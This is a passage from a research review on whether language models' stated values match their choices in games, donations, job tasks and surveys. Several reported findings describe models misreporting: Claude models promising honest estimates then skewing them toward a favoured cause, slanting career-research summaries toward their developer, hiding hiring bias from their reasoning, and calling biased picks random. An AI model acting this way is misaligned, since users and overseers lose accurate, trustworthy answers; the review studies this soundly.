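Over ten rounds, reasoning models did well at their partners' expense. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then gave less, and o1 gave somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, cooperation settled below 50%. Although o1 earned more within mixed groups, it lowered the earnings of the group as a whole. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, against 740 for groups made up entirely of o1.

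Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Members of only one group could reward and punish each other. In the human experiment on which they based the game, people moved to the group with sanctions and contributed 18.3 of 20 points. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 points, GPT-4o 13.7 and o1-mini only 5.4. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed 5 points or less.

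The paper's title links reasoning to low contributions, but o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 points at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single game, in which 30% of decisions were to give 5 points or less, so it is weak evidence that reasoning helps. Still, at the low and medium settings o3-mini mostly gave about half and rarely or never kept nearly everything.

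Another apparent conflict arises because people behave differently in the two games being compared. Llama 3.3 70B matches people in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B ends Bin Tareaf's game contributing 97%, when people contribute about 15%. Although the models differ, both give nearly everything. That resembles human behaviour only where sanctions have led people to give nearly everything too, so a fair test has to include games in which human cooperation breaks down.

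People and models also sustained cooperation in different ways. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. In this game, a reward transfers one point from the giver to the recipient, so the group's total stays the same. A punishment takes one point from the punisher and three from the person punished. A group that already cooperates loses nothing by preferring rewards, but rewards may not deter a determined free rider as well as punishments do.

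The length of the game matters too. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma, but a small model distilled from it (trained to imitate its answers) cooperated 73% of the time in Bin Tareaf's ten-round version. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but defecting is less attractive when the same partner returns. Longer games don't always keep cooperation high, however. When Bin Tareaf told Qwen3 8B to reason step by step, its cooperation over ten rounds fell by 99 percentage points.

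### What the prompt tells players to aim for

Models earn no real money, so the prompt either gives them a reason to keep their points or states no goal. Liu and colleagues found that telling models to maximise final earnings pushed contributions close to zero, leaving no room to study what else might reduce them, so they used neutral wording instead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also stated no goal.

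Gao and Raffo told their models to choose only to maximise total points, and most of them still cooperated more than 80% of the time with changing partners. Teo's competitive prompt also told models to earn as much as possible, and it lowered opening contributions in larger Qwen models but not in smaller ones. Small models may fail to work out that they maximise their points by keeping them, so their generous choices may reflect a misunderstanding of the payoffs. A generous choice by a larger model is better evidence of what it does when the prompt doesn't set a goal.

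Because the stated goal can matter this much, comparing contribution rates from studies with different prompts is risky, even when the payoffs are the same.

### Larger and newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Cooperation rates in repeated games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Opus 4.6.

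But the models didn't all face the same opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played both each other and simple programs with fixed strategies. The nine frontier models played only the programs, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. Among those nine, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% and Opus 4.6 71.5%, a much narrower range. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, since it cooperated 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated. It could explain part of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models and its larger ones.

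The larger models' reactions to their partners' moves are more informative than their overall cooperation rates. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% after a partner had defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. It is also a strict form of conditional cooperation, which Bin Tareaf's small models mostly lacked.

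In the last round, these models behave differently from each other and from people. People cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in this round, when defecting can no longer lose them their partner's future cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its decisions up to round nine, then never in round ten. Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may simply not plan for the end of the game.

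Tit-for-tat is enough to explain Claude's figure. If 59% of opponents cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6's usual responses would produce a cooperation rate of about 57% in round ten, without any special tendency to cooperate. Teo's small Qwen model also behaved as usual in the final round, and Teo suggests that planning backward from the end may require a larger model. The contrast between Gemini and Claude suggests that size isn't the only factor.

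Zheng and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, to re-create 30 classic social experiments. In each one, they changed one condition, let the simulated participants interact, and checked whether the outcome moved in the same direction as it had among people. They also asked each model directly which way the outcome would move. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction.

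| Model | Predicting the effect | Producing it in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 | 0.26 |

All eight models in the study predicted effects better than they produced them in simulation. For GLM-5.3, 66% of simulated effects went in the right direction, 21% in the wrong direction, and the rest showed no change. On the seven tasks from behavioural economics, the average scores were 0.84 for prediction and 0.30 for simulation. The simulations also did worse when an effect had to build up over several rounds or through other players' reactions.

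Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Zheng and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 its own predictions before the simulation, its score rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, which could be chance. The prediction scores may overstate the models' ability to predict, because the experiments are well known and their results are probably in the training data. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether a rule change will raise cooperation would do better to ask one of these models than to simulate the game with copies of it.

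## Donations, occupations and the match between stated values and choices

A model can state egalitarian values on a survey and give away half of its points in a game without the two being linked. To check for a link, researchers measure a respondent's values with a questionnaire, set a task in which those values should matter, and calculate how closely the choices follow the answers. They then do the same with people and compare the results. Donations suit this design because people can give to causes as different as a church and a nature reserve. Occupations suit it because jobs differ in whether they offer money, status, independence or the chance to help people.

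To test whether people's stated values match their choices, researchers compare respondents. For example, they check whether those who say they care more about protecting nature also give more to environmental groups. A model's default answers often barely change from run to run, so researchers need another source of variation. Some give one model several persona prompts, some compare many models, and some compare one model's answers about many things.

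### Donations by models with prompted values

Yehudai and colleagues gave seven open models the 40-portrait questionnaire and several measures of behaviour, using their ten persona prompts, each naming and briefly describing one of Schwartz's values. They ran each prompt 100 times.

In the donation-causes questionnaire, respondents rate how likely they are to donate to each of nine kinds of cause, including environmental organisations, international aid, religious organisations, the arts and sports clubs. In the paired charity game, a player receives 15 shekels (about $3.50) and can either keep them or give them up so that an anonymous partner and a cause of the player's choice receive 15 shekels each. A purely self-interested player keeps the money, although giving it up gives others twice as much.

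The score is the correlation between two tables, one for the model and one for people, that show how values are linked to behaviours. For the nine causes, each table contains 90 correlations, such as the one between valuing tradition and being likely to donate to a religious organisation. The scores for four measures of behaviour were as follows.

| Measure | Human data | Average score | Range across models |
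|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | 46 Israeli business students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Likelihood of donating to nine causes | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Self-reported helping and sharing | 585 young Italian adults | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |
| Self-reported everyday behaviour | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |

The charity game has the highest score but the weakest evidence. Players make a single decision and report it both as a leaning on a seven-point scale and as a final choice, so the score compares only 10 or 20 pairs of correlations. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.95.

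The prompts come close to naming some of the nine causes, so the score of 0.45 is lower than one might expect. The universalism prompt mentions environmental protection, and the tradition prompt mentions religion and being devout. A model could reproduce part of the human pattern just by connecting these words to the matching causes. In the causes questionnaire, respondents also report only what they think they would do. Of the four measures, only the charity game requires a decision about money.

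Simulated people can show the same relationship between values and donations as real people but give different amounts. Suppose four people rate universalism at 2, 3, 4 and 5 and give $10, $20, $30 and $40 to an environmental charity. Four simulated people with the same ratings give $60, $70, $80 and $90. The correlation between value and donation is a perfect 1 in both groups, but the simulated people give three times as much on average. A charity could use such a simulation to guess which supporters prefer which cause, but not to forecast its income. You also can't tell from the scores how often a model kept the 15 shekels.

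The design also builds in a link between values and behaviour, because the same prompt influences both the questionnaire answers and the donations. Yehudai and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the description of the value with a completed value questionnaire. The average score across all the behaviour measures fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore infer a person's likely behaviour from their questionnaire answers, but the test doesn't show whether the models' own choices follow the answers they give by default.

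### Dividing money among places of worship

Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, compared decisions instead of correlations. They gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and six models, and ran each model 100 times on every task. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are historical.

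In one task, a user has to distribute $2,000 among two churches, a mosque and two Buddhist temples as part of a town's religious freedom initiative. The prompt gives the neighbourhood's religious make-up, which in one version is 75% Christian, 5% Muslim and 10% Buddhist. The user doesn't say what would be fair, and at least three reasonable rules lead to very different divisions.

| Rule | Each church | The mosque | Each temple |
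|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all five places | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Equal shares for the three religions | $333 | $667 | $333 |
| Shares in proportion to residents | $833 | $111 | $111 |

People divided the money in proportion to the number of residents 44% of the time, significantly more often than any of the models did. Since people did something else more than half the time, a model that always followed the proportional rule wouldn't match them either. The crowdworkers often disagreed with each other on other tasks too. On the 22 tasks with distinct categories of answer, their agreement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

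The choice of numbers can hide which rule a respondent follows. In another version of the task, the neighbourhood is 36% Christian, 18% Muslim and 36% Buddhist. Each place of worship then serves the same share of residents, so giving $400 to each is both an equal and a proportional division. Arunasalam and colleagues also didn't measure the respondents' values separately, so an equal split could come from concern for minority religions or from the tendency to split evenly that many models show in the dictator game.

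In one task, respondents introduced a businessperson who had won an alumni award, choosing five of the winner's ten accomplishments to mention. Seven concerned business, and the others were surfing, volunteering at a homeless shelter and donating $500,000 to a place of worship. Among crowdworkers, 68% mentioned at least one of these three, but none of the models ever did. Models usually rate helping others as important on questionnaires, so this is a small example of a stated value having no visible effect on a task where it could have mattered.

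### Choosing, ranking and filling jobs

Researchers could ask a model to choose a job for itself, to rank jobs by their worth, or to match people to jobs. These tasks need different human data for comparison. A model that ranks nursing above banking might still reasonably advise a particular user to become a banker.

It is natural to compare a model's job choices with the values of people who do each kind of work. In 2004, the psychologists Ariel Knafo and Lilach Sagiv mapped the values of workers in 32 occupations. Researchers could have a model answer a value questionnaire as a worker in each of these occupations, or ask it which occupation it would choose, and compare the results with such a map. None of the closest existing studies of language models used an occupation measure that psychologists have validated on people, so they provide little evidence about which kinds of work a model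 favours.

In the job-search experiment by Cook and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the prompt casts the model as an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse it, collect the benefit and wait for the next one. The jobs differ only in pay, so the task measures patience rather than choice of occupation.

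Economists describe patience with a discount factor *β*. If *β* is 0.8, a dollar tomorrow is worth 80 cents today. For an unemployed worker, accepting a job that pays *w* a day for ever is worth *w*/(1 − *β*), and waiting is worth today's benefit plus *β* times the expected value of choosing again tomorrow. Suppose the benefit is $80 a day and daily wage offers are equally likely to be $100 or $200. With *β* = 0.2, accepting $100 is worth $100/0.8 = $125 and waiting is worth $80 + 0.2 × ($125 + $250)/2 = $117.50, so the worker takes the job. With *β* = 0.8, accepting is worth $500 and waiting is worth at least $80 + 0.8 × ($500 + $1,000)/2 = $680, so the worker holds out for a better offer. Researchers can vary the wage to find the lowest one a model accepts, then calculate its *β* from that wage.

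The models' average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8, well below usual estimates for people. Taken literally, even a daily factor of 0.8 would make a dollar next week worth only 21 cents today. But the estimates are too unstable to describe a fixed preference. For most models they varied widely even with the same prompt. Four of seven models were more patient in the job search than in an equivalent problem about selling a financial asset, and two were less patient. Nearly all the models also sometimes accepted a wage below the unemployment benefit, which no degree of impatience can explain.

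*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also covers choices at work. Its benchmark, ValAct-15K, is built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. A fifth of the requests concern careers and work, and the rest deal with money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers arranged these 20 actions into five questions with four options each. A question about a problem at work might offer a choice between an action meant to express security and one meant to express achievement.

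These questions are about how to act in a given job, not which occupation to enter. The main comparisons with people also combine careers with the other four subjects. However, the models' value profiles for careers, money and education were similar to each other and clearly different from those for relationships and ethics, so a single list of a model's values would be a poor guide to its career advice.

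Another of Arunasalam and colleagues' tasks comes closest to ranking jobs. Respondents wrote a short program that decides who gets a $1,000 emergency payment, given each person's age and occupation (doctor, lawyer, student, retired, clerk or professor). People used occupation in 86% of their programs and age in 84%. GPT-4o used age in 25% of its programs and Claude in 95%. The task is about who needs money in an emergency, not which work is more valuable.

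Recruitment is a clearer case of matching people to jobs. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) cites hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning. In the paper's own experiment, on career advice, a user has an interesting research job at one AI company and an offer from another that pays better and includes a team to lead, but the work is duller. The user asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries.

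All the Claude models tested presented the research as more favourable to leaving a job when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. A user who saw only one reply could not notice this difference.

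### Questionnaire answers and choices in the same models

ValAct-15K allows a direct test of whether stated values match choices, because Huang and colleagues gave respondents both the scenarios and the 40-portrait questionnaire. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and recruited 55 Americans, 47 of whom passed the attention checks. Each respondent has a questionnaire score and a scenario score for each of ten values. The scenario score records how often the respondent picked the action written for that value.

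The models' average questionnaire scores correlated with people's at 0.91, and their average scenario scores correlated with people's at 0.99. The correlation between questionnaire and scenario scores was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for people. Models and people can agree with each other on both tests even if neither group's choices match its ratings. This would happen, for example, if both groups rated a value highly on the questionnaire but seldom chose it in the scenarios.

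The figure of 0.99 measures agreement with an average that few individuals may resemble. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, whereas every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher in the scenarios. Huang and colleagues found that the models' profiles were still distinguishable from people's, mainly because the models' scores were more pronounced.

The way the questions were written may explain both the close agreement and the weak link to the questionnaire. In one example, a parent's former partner wants their three-year-old to meet his new girlfriend, despite an agreement to discuss such a step first. One option is to propose a meeting to revisit the agreement, and another is to remind him of the family traditions they both agreed to uphold. Someone who values tradition highly may still propose the meeting because it is better advice. If the questions often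 have one option that is more sensible than the others, people and models will choose it whatever their values.

Huang and colleagues checked that the actions express the intended values, and two experts identified the right action 91.3% of the time. But the four actions may not be equally good advice. To find out, researchers could ask a separate group, without mentioning values, to rate how useful each action is, then test whether respondents' values predict their choices among equally useful actions.

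Misunderstanding the values explains little of the gap. When the researchers named a value and asked for the action that fits it best, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value strongly, with Gemini dropping the most, by 3.9 percentage points on average. Huang and colleagues interpret this as resistance to playing a role, but the models could also be playing the role realistically, since a person who prizes achievement has other values too and won't always pick the most ambitious option.

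### Claims about altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested only altruism, in 24 models. Each model rated its agreement with 15 statements about altruism on a seven-point scale, then made forced choices in 17 scenarios. In one scenario, the model chose whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. In another, it chose whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help.

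The average rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converts to 77.5% of the way up the scale. The models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this gap of about 12 percentage points overconfidence, and reports that the gap exceeded 5 points for 18 of the 24 models. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with 89% on the ratings and 56% on the choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81% on the ratings and 85% on the choices.

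The two percentages measure different things, however. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 is not a prediction that the model will make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time. If Andric had replaced the drowning stranger with a neighbour who needs to borrow an umbrella, the same models would probably have made more altruistic choices, and the gap would have shrunk. To measure overconfidence, researchers would need to ask each model how often it expects to choose the altruistic option in scenarios like these.

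The correlation between ratings and choices avoids this problem, because it depends only on whether models with higher altruism self-ratings also make altruistic choices more often. It was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66. With 24 models, the results are consistent with anything from no link to a fairly strong one.

Andric also had the models sort words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest and other-interest. They did this almost perfectly, but the task requires only knowing what the words mean, so the weak correlation between the results and the models' choices (0.22) is unsurprising.

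The prompts also told each model that it was advising a friend, so its answers were recommendations about somebody else's money or safety. As Andric acknowledges, recommending altruism to others is different from practising it. The difference can be large. Cook and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout advised people dividing money in a dictator game to keep nearly everything, but gave away almost half when it played the game itself. Choosing to wait for help while a stranger drowns may also reflect safety advice more than a lack of concern.

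### When preferences affect choices too much

In Betley and colleagues' experiments, the models' choices closely followed their stated preferences, even when the user had asked for a random choice. The models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, a group of friends who couldn't agree asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

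Giving the models a source of randomness did not reliably remove the bias. When GPT-5.5 could look up the current time to a millionth of a second, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits would mean only after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads is the obvious match for the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. The models mostly described their choices as random. They often rated the same activities highly and considered them good for the user, so some of the bias may come from trying to help.

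The link is probably strong here and weak in ValAct-15K because Betley and colleagues asked about particular activities and then offered the same activities as choices, whereas Huang and colleagues asked about broad values and then offered actions that involve many other considerations. How much a model likes hiking is a better guide to whether it will choose a hike than how much it values stimulation is to what it will do about a difficult manager. Questionnaires about broad values can therefore be accurate but of little use for predicting particular choices.

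Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments tested whether models would sacrifice accuracy to help a good cause. A user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half of the prompts, the good cause benefits from a low estimate instead. The threshold is the model's median estimate without the bet, so if the bet had no effect, the model's estimates would benefit the good cause half of the time.

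Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favoured the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was taking the donation into account. The Claude models often wrote that they would ignore the bet and give an honest estimate, then revised their figures until the good cause won. Their choices were consistent with concern for good outcomes but not with the honesty they had just committed to, and developers want both values in a model.

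Moral concern may not fully explain the bias. It was among the strongest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so the models may also have been trying to spare people embarrassment. Betley and colleagues inferred the models' values in this task from their behaviour, not from a questionnaire. In a smaller experiment closer to ordinary work, they found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

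### Training on survey answers

If stated values and choices have a common source in a model, training it to answer a value survey differently should also change its behaviour. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values and recorded how each model rated them from 1 to 6. They then trained separate versions of each model, each to give one value's statements a rating of 1 and leave its other ratings unchanged. They trained a control version the same way on all of the model's original ratings.

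The main test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. The researchers measured how far the probabilities of the model's verdicts moved in the expected direction. A move from one verdict to its opposite counts twice, so a score of 10 can mean that only 5 percentage points of probability moved between them. The table gives the scores for six of the values.

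| Value that training lowered | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Most of the scores are positive, so training a model only on survey ratings can change its judgements of situations that are not in the survey. The average score across all the values tested was 5.1 for Falcon, 10.6 for Llama and 18.5 for Qwen. Security alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's average, which would be about 9.5 if security were excluded.

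The clearest failure was on conformity, where training lowered the models' survey ratings but moved their verdicts slightly in the wrong direction in all three cases. Nie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the statements matters, since statements about taking action transferred better than statements about restraint or deference. The result shows that a developer can change a model's stated values without changing its verdicts to match.

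The paper's claims have become more cautious since it first appeared. The original abstract, under the title *Survey-to-Behavior*, reported substantial shifts in the models' behaviour. The current version reports that the effect depends strongly on the model and the value, and it treats a second test, in text-based adventure games, as secondary evidence. These games reward players for reaching goals, and lowering the value of achievement had the clearest effect in them, while lowering power had mixed effects. The main test had models judge strangers' behaviour on Reddit, which is different from acting, so it can't establish how the trained models would behave when handling a user's money.

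*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models state with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios. It found a mismatch that persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly about values before writing. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

### The gap in people

People's choices also depart from their stated values, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself make a model unlike people. Of these studies, only the one by Huang and colleagues measured the gap in both models and people. It found correlations of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, which are too uncertain to rank. Each correlation appears to be based on ten pairs of questionnaire and scenario scores, which would give a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.8 for models and about −0.3 to 0.8 for people. The studies by Andric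 and by Betley and colleagues compared models only with each other or with a neutral baseline, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

Psychologists usually ask whether someone who rates a value higher than other people do also acts on it more. Huang and colleagues' figures don't show this either. The two questions can have opposite answers, as in this example.

| | Rating of benevolence | Benevolent actions chosen | Rating of achievement | Achievement actions chosen |
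|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 20% | 5 | 40% |
| Ben | 4 | 10% | 3 | 30% |

Anna and Ben both rate benevolence above achievement but choose achievement more often, so each seems to act against their stated priorities. But Anna rates both values higher than Ben does and acts on both more often, so their ratings correctly predict how the two differ. Yehudai and colleagues' correlations measure this kind of difference between respondents, while Huang and colleagues' measure how well one profile's ratings match its choices. A model could resemble people on one of these measures but not the other.

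Random error also weakens the link in people. When Huang and colleagues' participants saw a scenario twice in the same session, with the options in a different order, they chose the same action only 69.4% of the time. Psychologists estimate the effect of such inconsistency with the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as only 0.39. Part of an individual's apparent hypocrisy may therefore be measurement error.

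Random error is less likely to explain the models' gap. Most of them answered all 15,000 questions with five versions of the prompt, at a temperature at or near 0, so chance variation largely averages out. The gap more likely comes from a consistent difference between how the models rate portraits and how they choose actions. Since all ten models made almost the same choices, a user who doubts one model's advice and asks another will probably get advice that reflects the same priorities.

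## Sensitivity to wording and memory of published experiments

A comparison with people is only informative if the model responds to what the question means. Its answer may instead depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first. It may also come from memorisation, meaning that the model reproduces a published survey or experiment from its training data. Researchers can test for both problems by changing a question or game in ways that should either leave the answer the same or clearly change it.

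### Option order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results describe older models. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter, then repeated the question with the options in other orders. Every model favoured the letter A, and small models did so most strongly.

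Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for. If A is "male" and B is "female", the model seems to represent a population that is 80% male. If the options are swapped, the population seems to be 80% female. Averaging over both orders gives 50% each, because the model's choice depends only on the letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over orders in this way and found that the answers of models without post-training were close to an even split on question after question. People's answers are often very uneven. For example, most people say they have not given birth in the past year.

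A model whose answers split evenly will seem closest to the most evenly divided group of people. If young people split 55 to 45 on a question and old people 80 to 20, the model matches the young people more closely, but the match doesn't reflect shared opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent closeness between models and particular groups, both on their own surveys and on other researchers'. Post-training made the models' answers vary more between questions but left them more even than those of any human population compared.

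Tests from 2026 disagree about how much of the problem remains. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models change their answers to please users, checked option order in several recent models. Listing an answer first made a model only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer to an item in all 33 runs, 12 of which reversed the options. GPT-5 mini was the exception, favouring the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions but the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely.

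Order mattered much more in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained three models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how the mixture changed their agreement with the opinions. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the direction of the measured change. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their support for tweets from 1 to 5. Rewording the request and reversing the scale moved the ratings by 1.05 points on average, after correcting for the reversal. Two random ratings would differ by 1.6 points on average, so the models were more consistent than chance, but not by much. The study made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect.

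Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers read the model's answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several methods and found that looking up the probabilities of the options gave poor agreement between the original and reversed scales. Agreement was better when the model chose one option, or when it wrote freely and its text was then classified. Williams and colleagues found that reversing the scale moved the average answers of Phi-3 by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they suggest the model's small size as one reason.

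A fixed option order can also distort a benchmark unnoticed. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 224 dilemmas with two defensible options. The score is how often a model picks the more secular option, or the one that favours personal freedom and equality. The researchers always listed the options in the same order, and the option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it from the wording. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore look secular and liberal. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but the researchers did not record its size.

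The models' scores in this benchmark also depended strongly on their role in the dilemma. On average, they chose the option that counts towards the score 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% when judging somebody else's behaviour. The models' ranking was more stable across roles than expected by chance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role. But a stable ranking doesn't help much in comparing models with people, because an agreement score depends on how high or low the answers are.

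A general tendency to agree with statements would also distort a model's survey answers. Meyer and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires often include reversed items, such as "I am quiet" alongside "I am talkative". People who agree with one kind of item tend to disagree with the other, and their average scores on the two kinds correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlation was between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with their opposites. Schwartz's portraits have no reversed items to reveal this tendency, although subtracting each respondent's average rating removes much of its effect.

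### Forced choices

Many researchers have to push models to answer at all. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this pressure on ten older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements about subjects such as the economy, religion and sex, and four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, four models never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often gave none for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then made the instruction increasingly forceful, ending with a warning that the user's grandmother would die. Mistral 7B complied with every version, while the GPT-4 models rarely answered.

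Two of the models that did comply, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, then took the test with ten wordings of the opening question, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion". Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the same test, although all of both models' results fell in the libertarian-left quadrant.

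Röttger and colleagues also asked the models to take a clear stance in free-form text, such as a blog post. Mistral then mostly disagreed with 23 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and GPT-3.5 made the same switch on 19. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated agreement, whatever the statement was about.

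The evidence on newer models is mixed. Pourdavood's instruction to complete the survey made Claude Sonnet 4 answer far more often but hardly changed the answers it gave. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on a political questionnaire and found that wording, language and answer format could all change a model's position. Answer format also affected numerical responses in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulates people's attitudes to retirement. Qwen3 14B gave a smooth spread of answers when it could choose any number from 0 to 100, but its answers bunched around a few values when it had to choose multiples of 10.

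### Unstable cultural rankings

Small changes in format can shift a model's answers by more than the differences between countries that researchers want to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore appear to move from one country's opinions to another's because the format had changed.

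In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had GPT-4o compare saving lives in every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time, and the ranking disappeared.

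Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced-choice format largely creates such preferences. Their result doesn't quite establish this, because they presented each pair in both orders, which should cancel a simple habit of favouring the country listed first. GPT-4o may have had weak leanings that it expressed only when it couldn't abstain, as people sometimes do. But a weak leaning that disappears when the model may call two lives equal is poor evidence of a deep bias.

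Short questionnaires add to the instability. Khan and colleagues grouped countries using all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, then using only some of them. In both human and simulated data, groupings based on very few dimensions agreed with the full one barely better than chance. This is a reason to distrust any claim about which culture a model most resembles if it is based on only a handful of questions.

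### Changes of form and content in games

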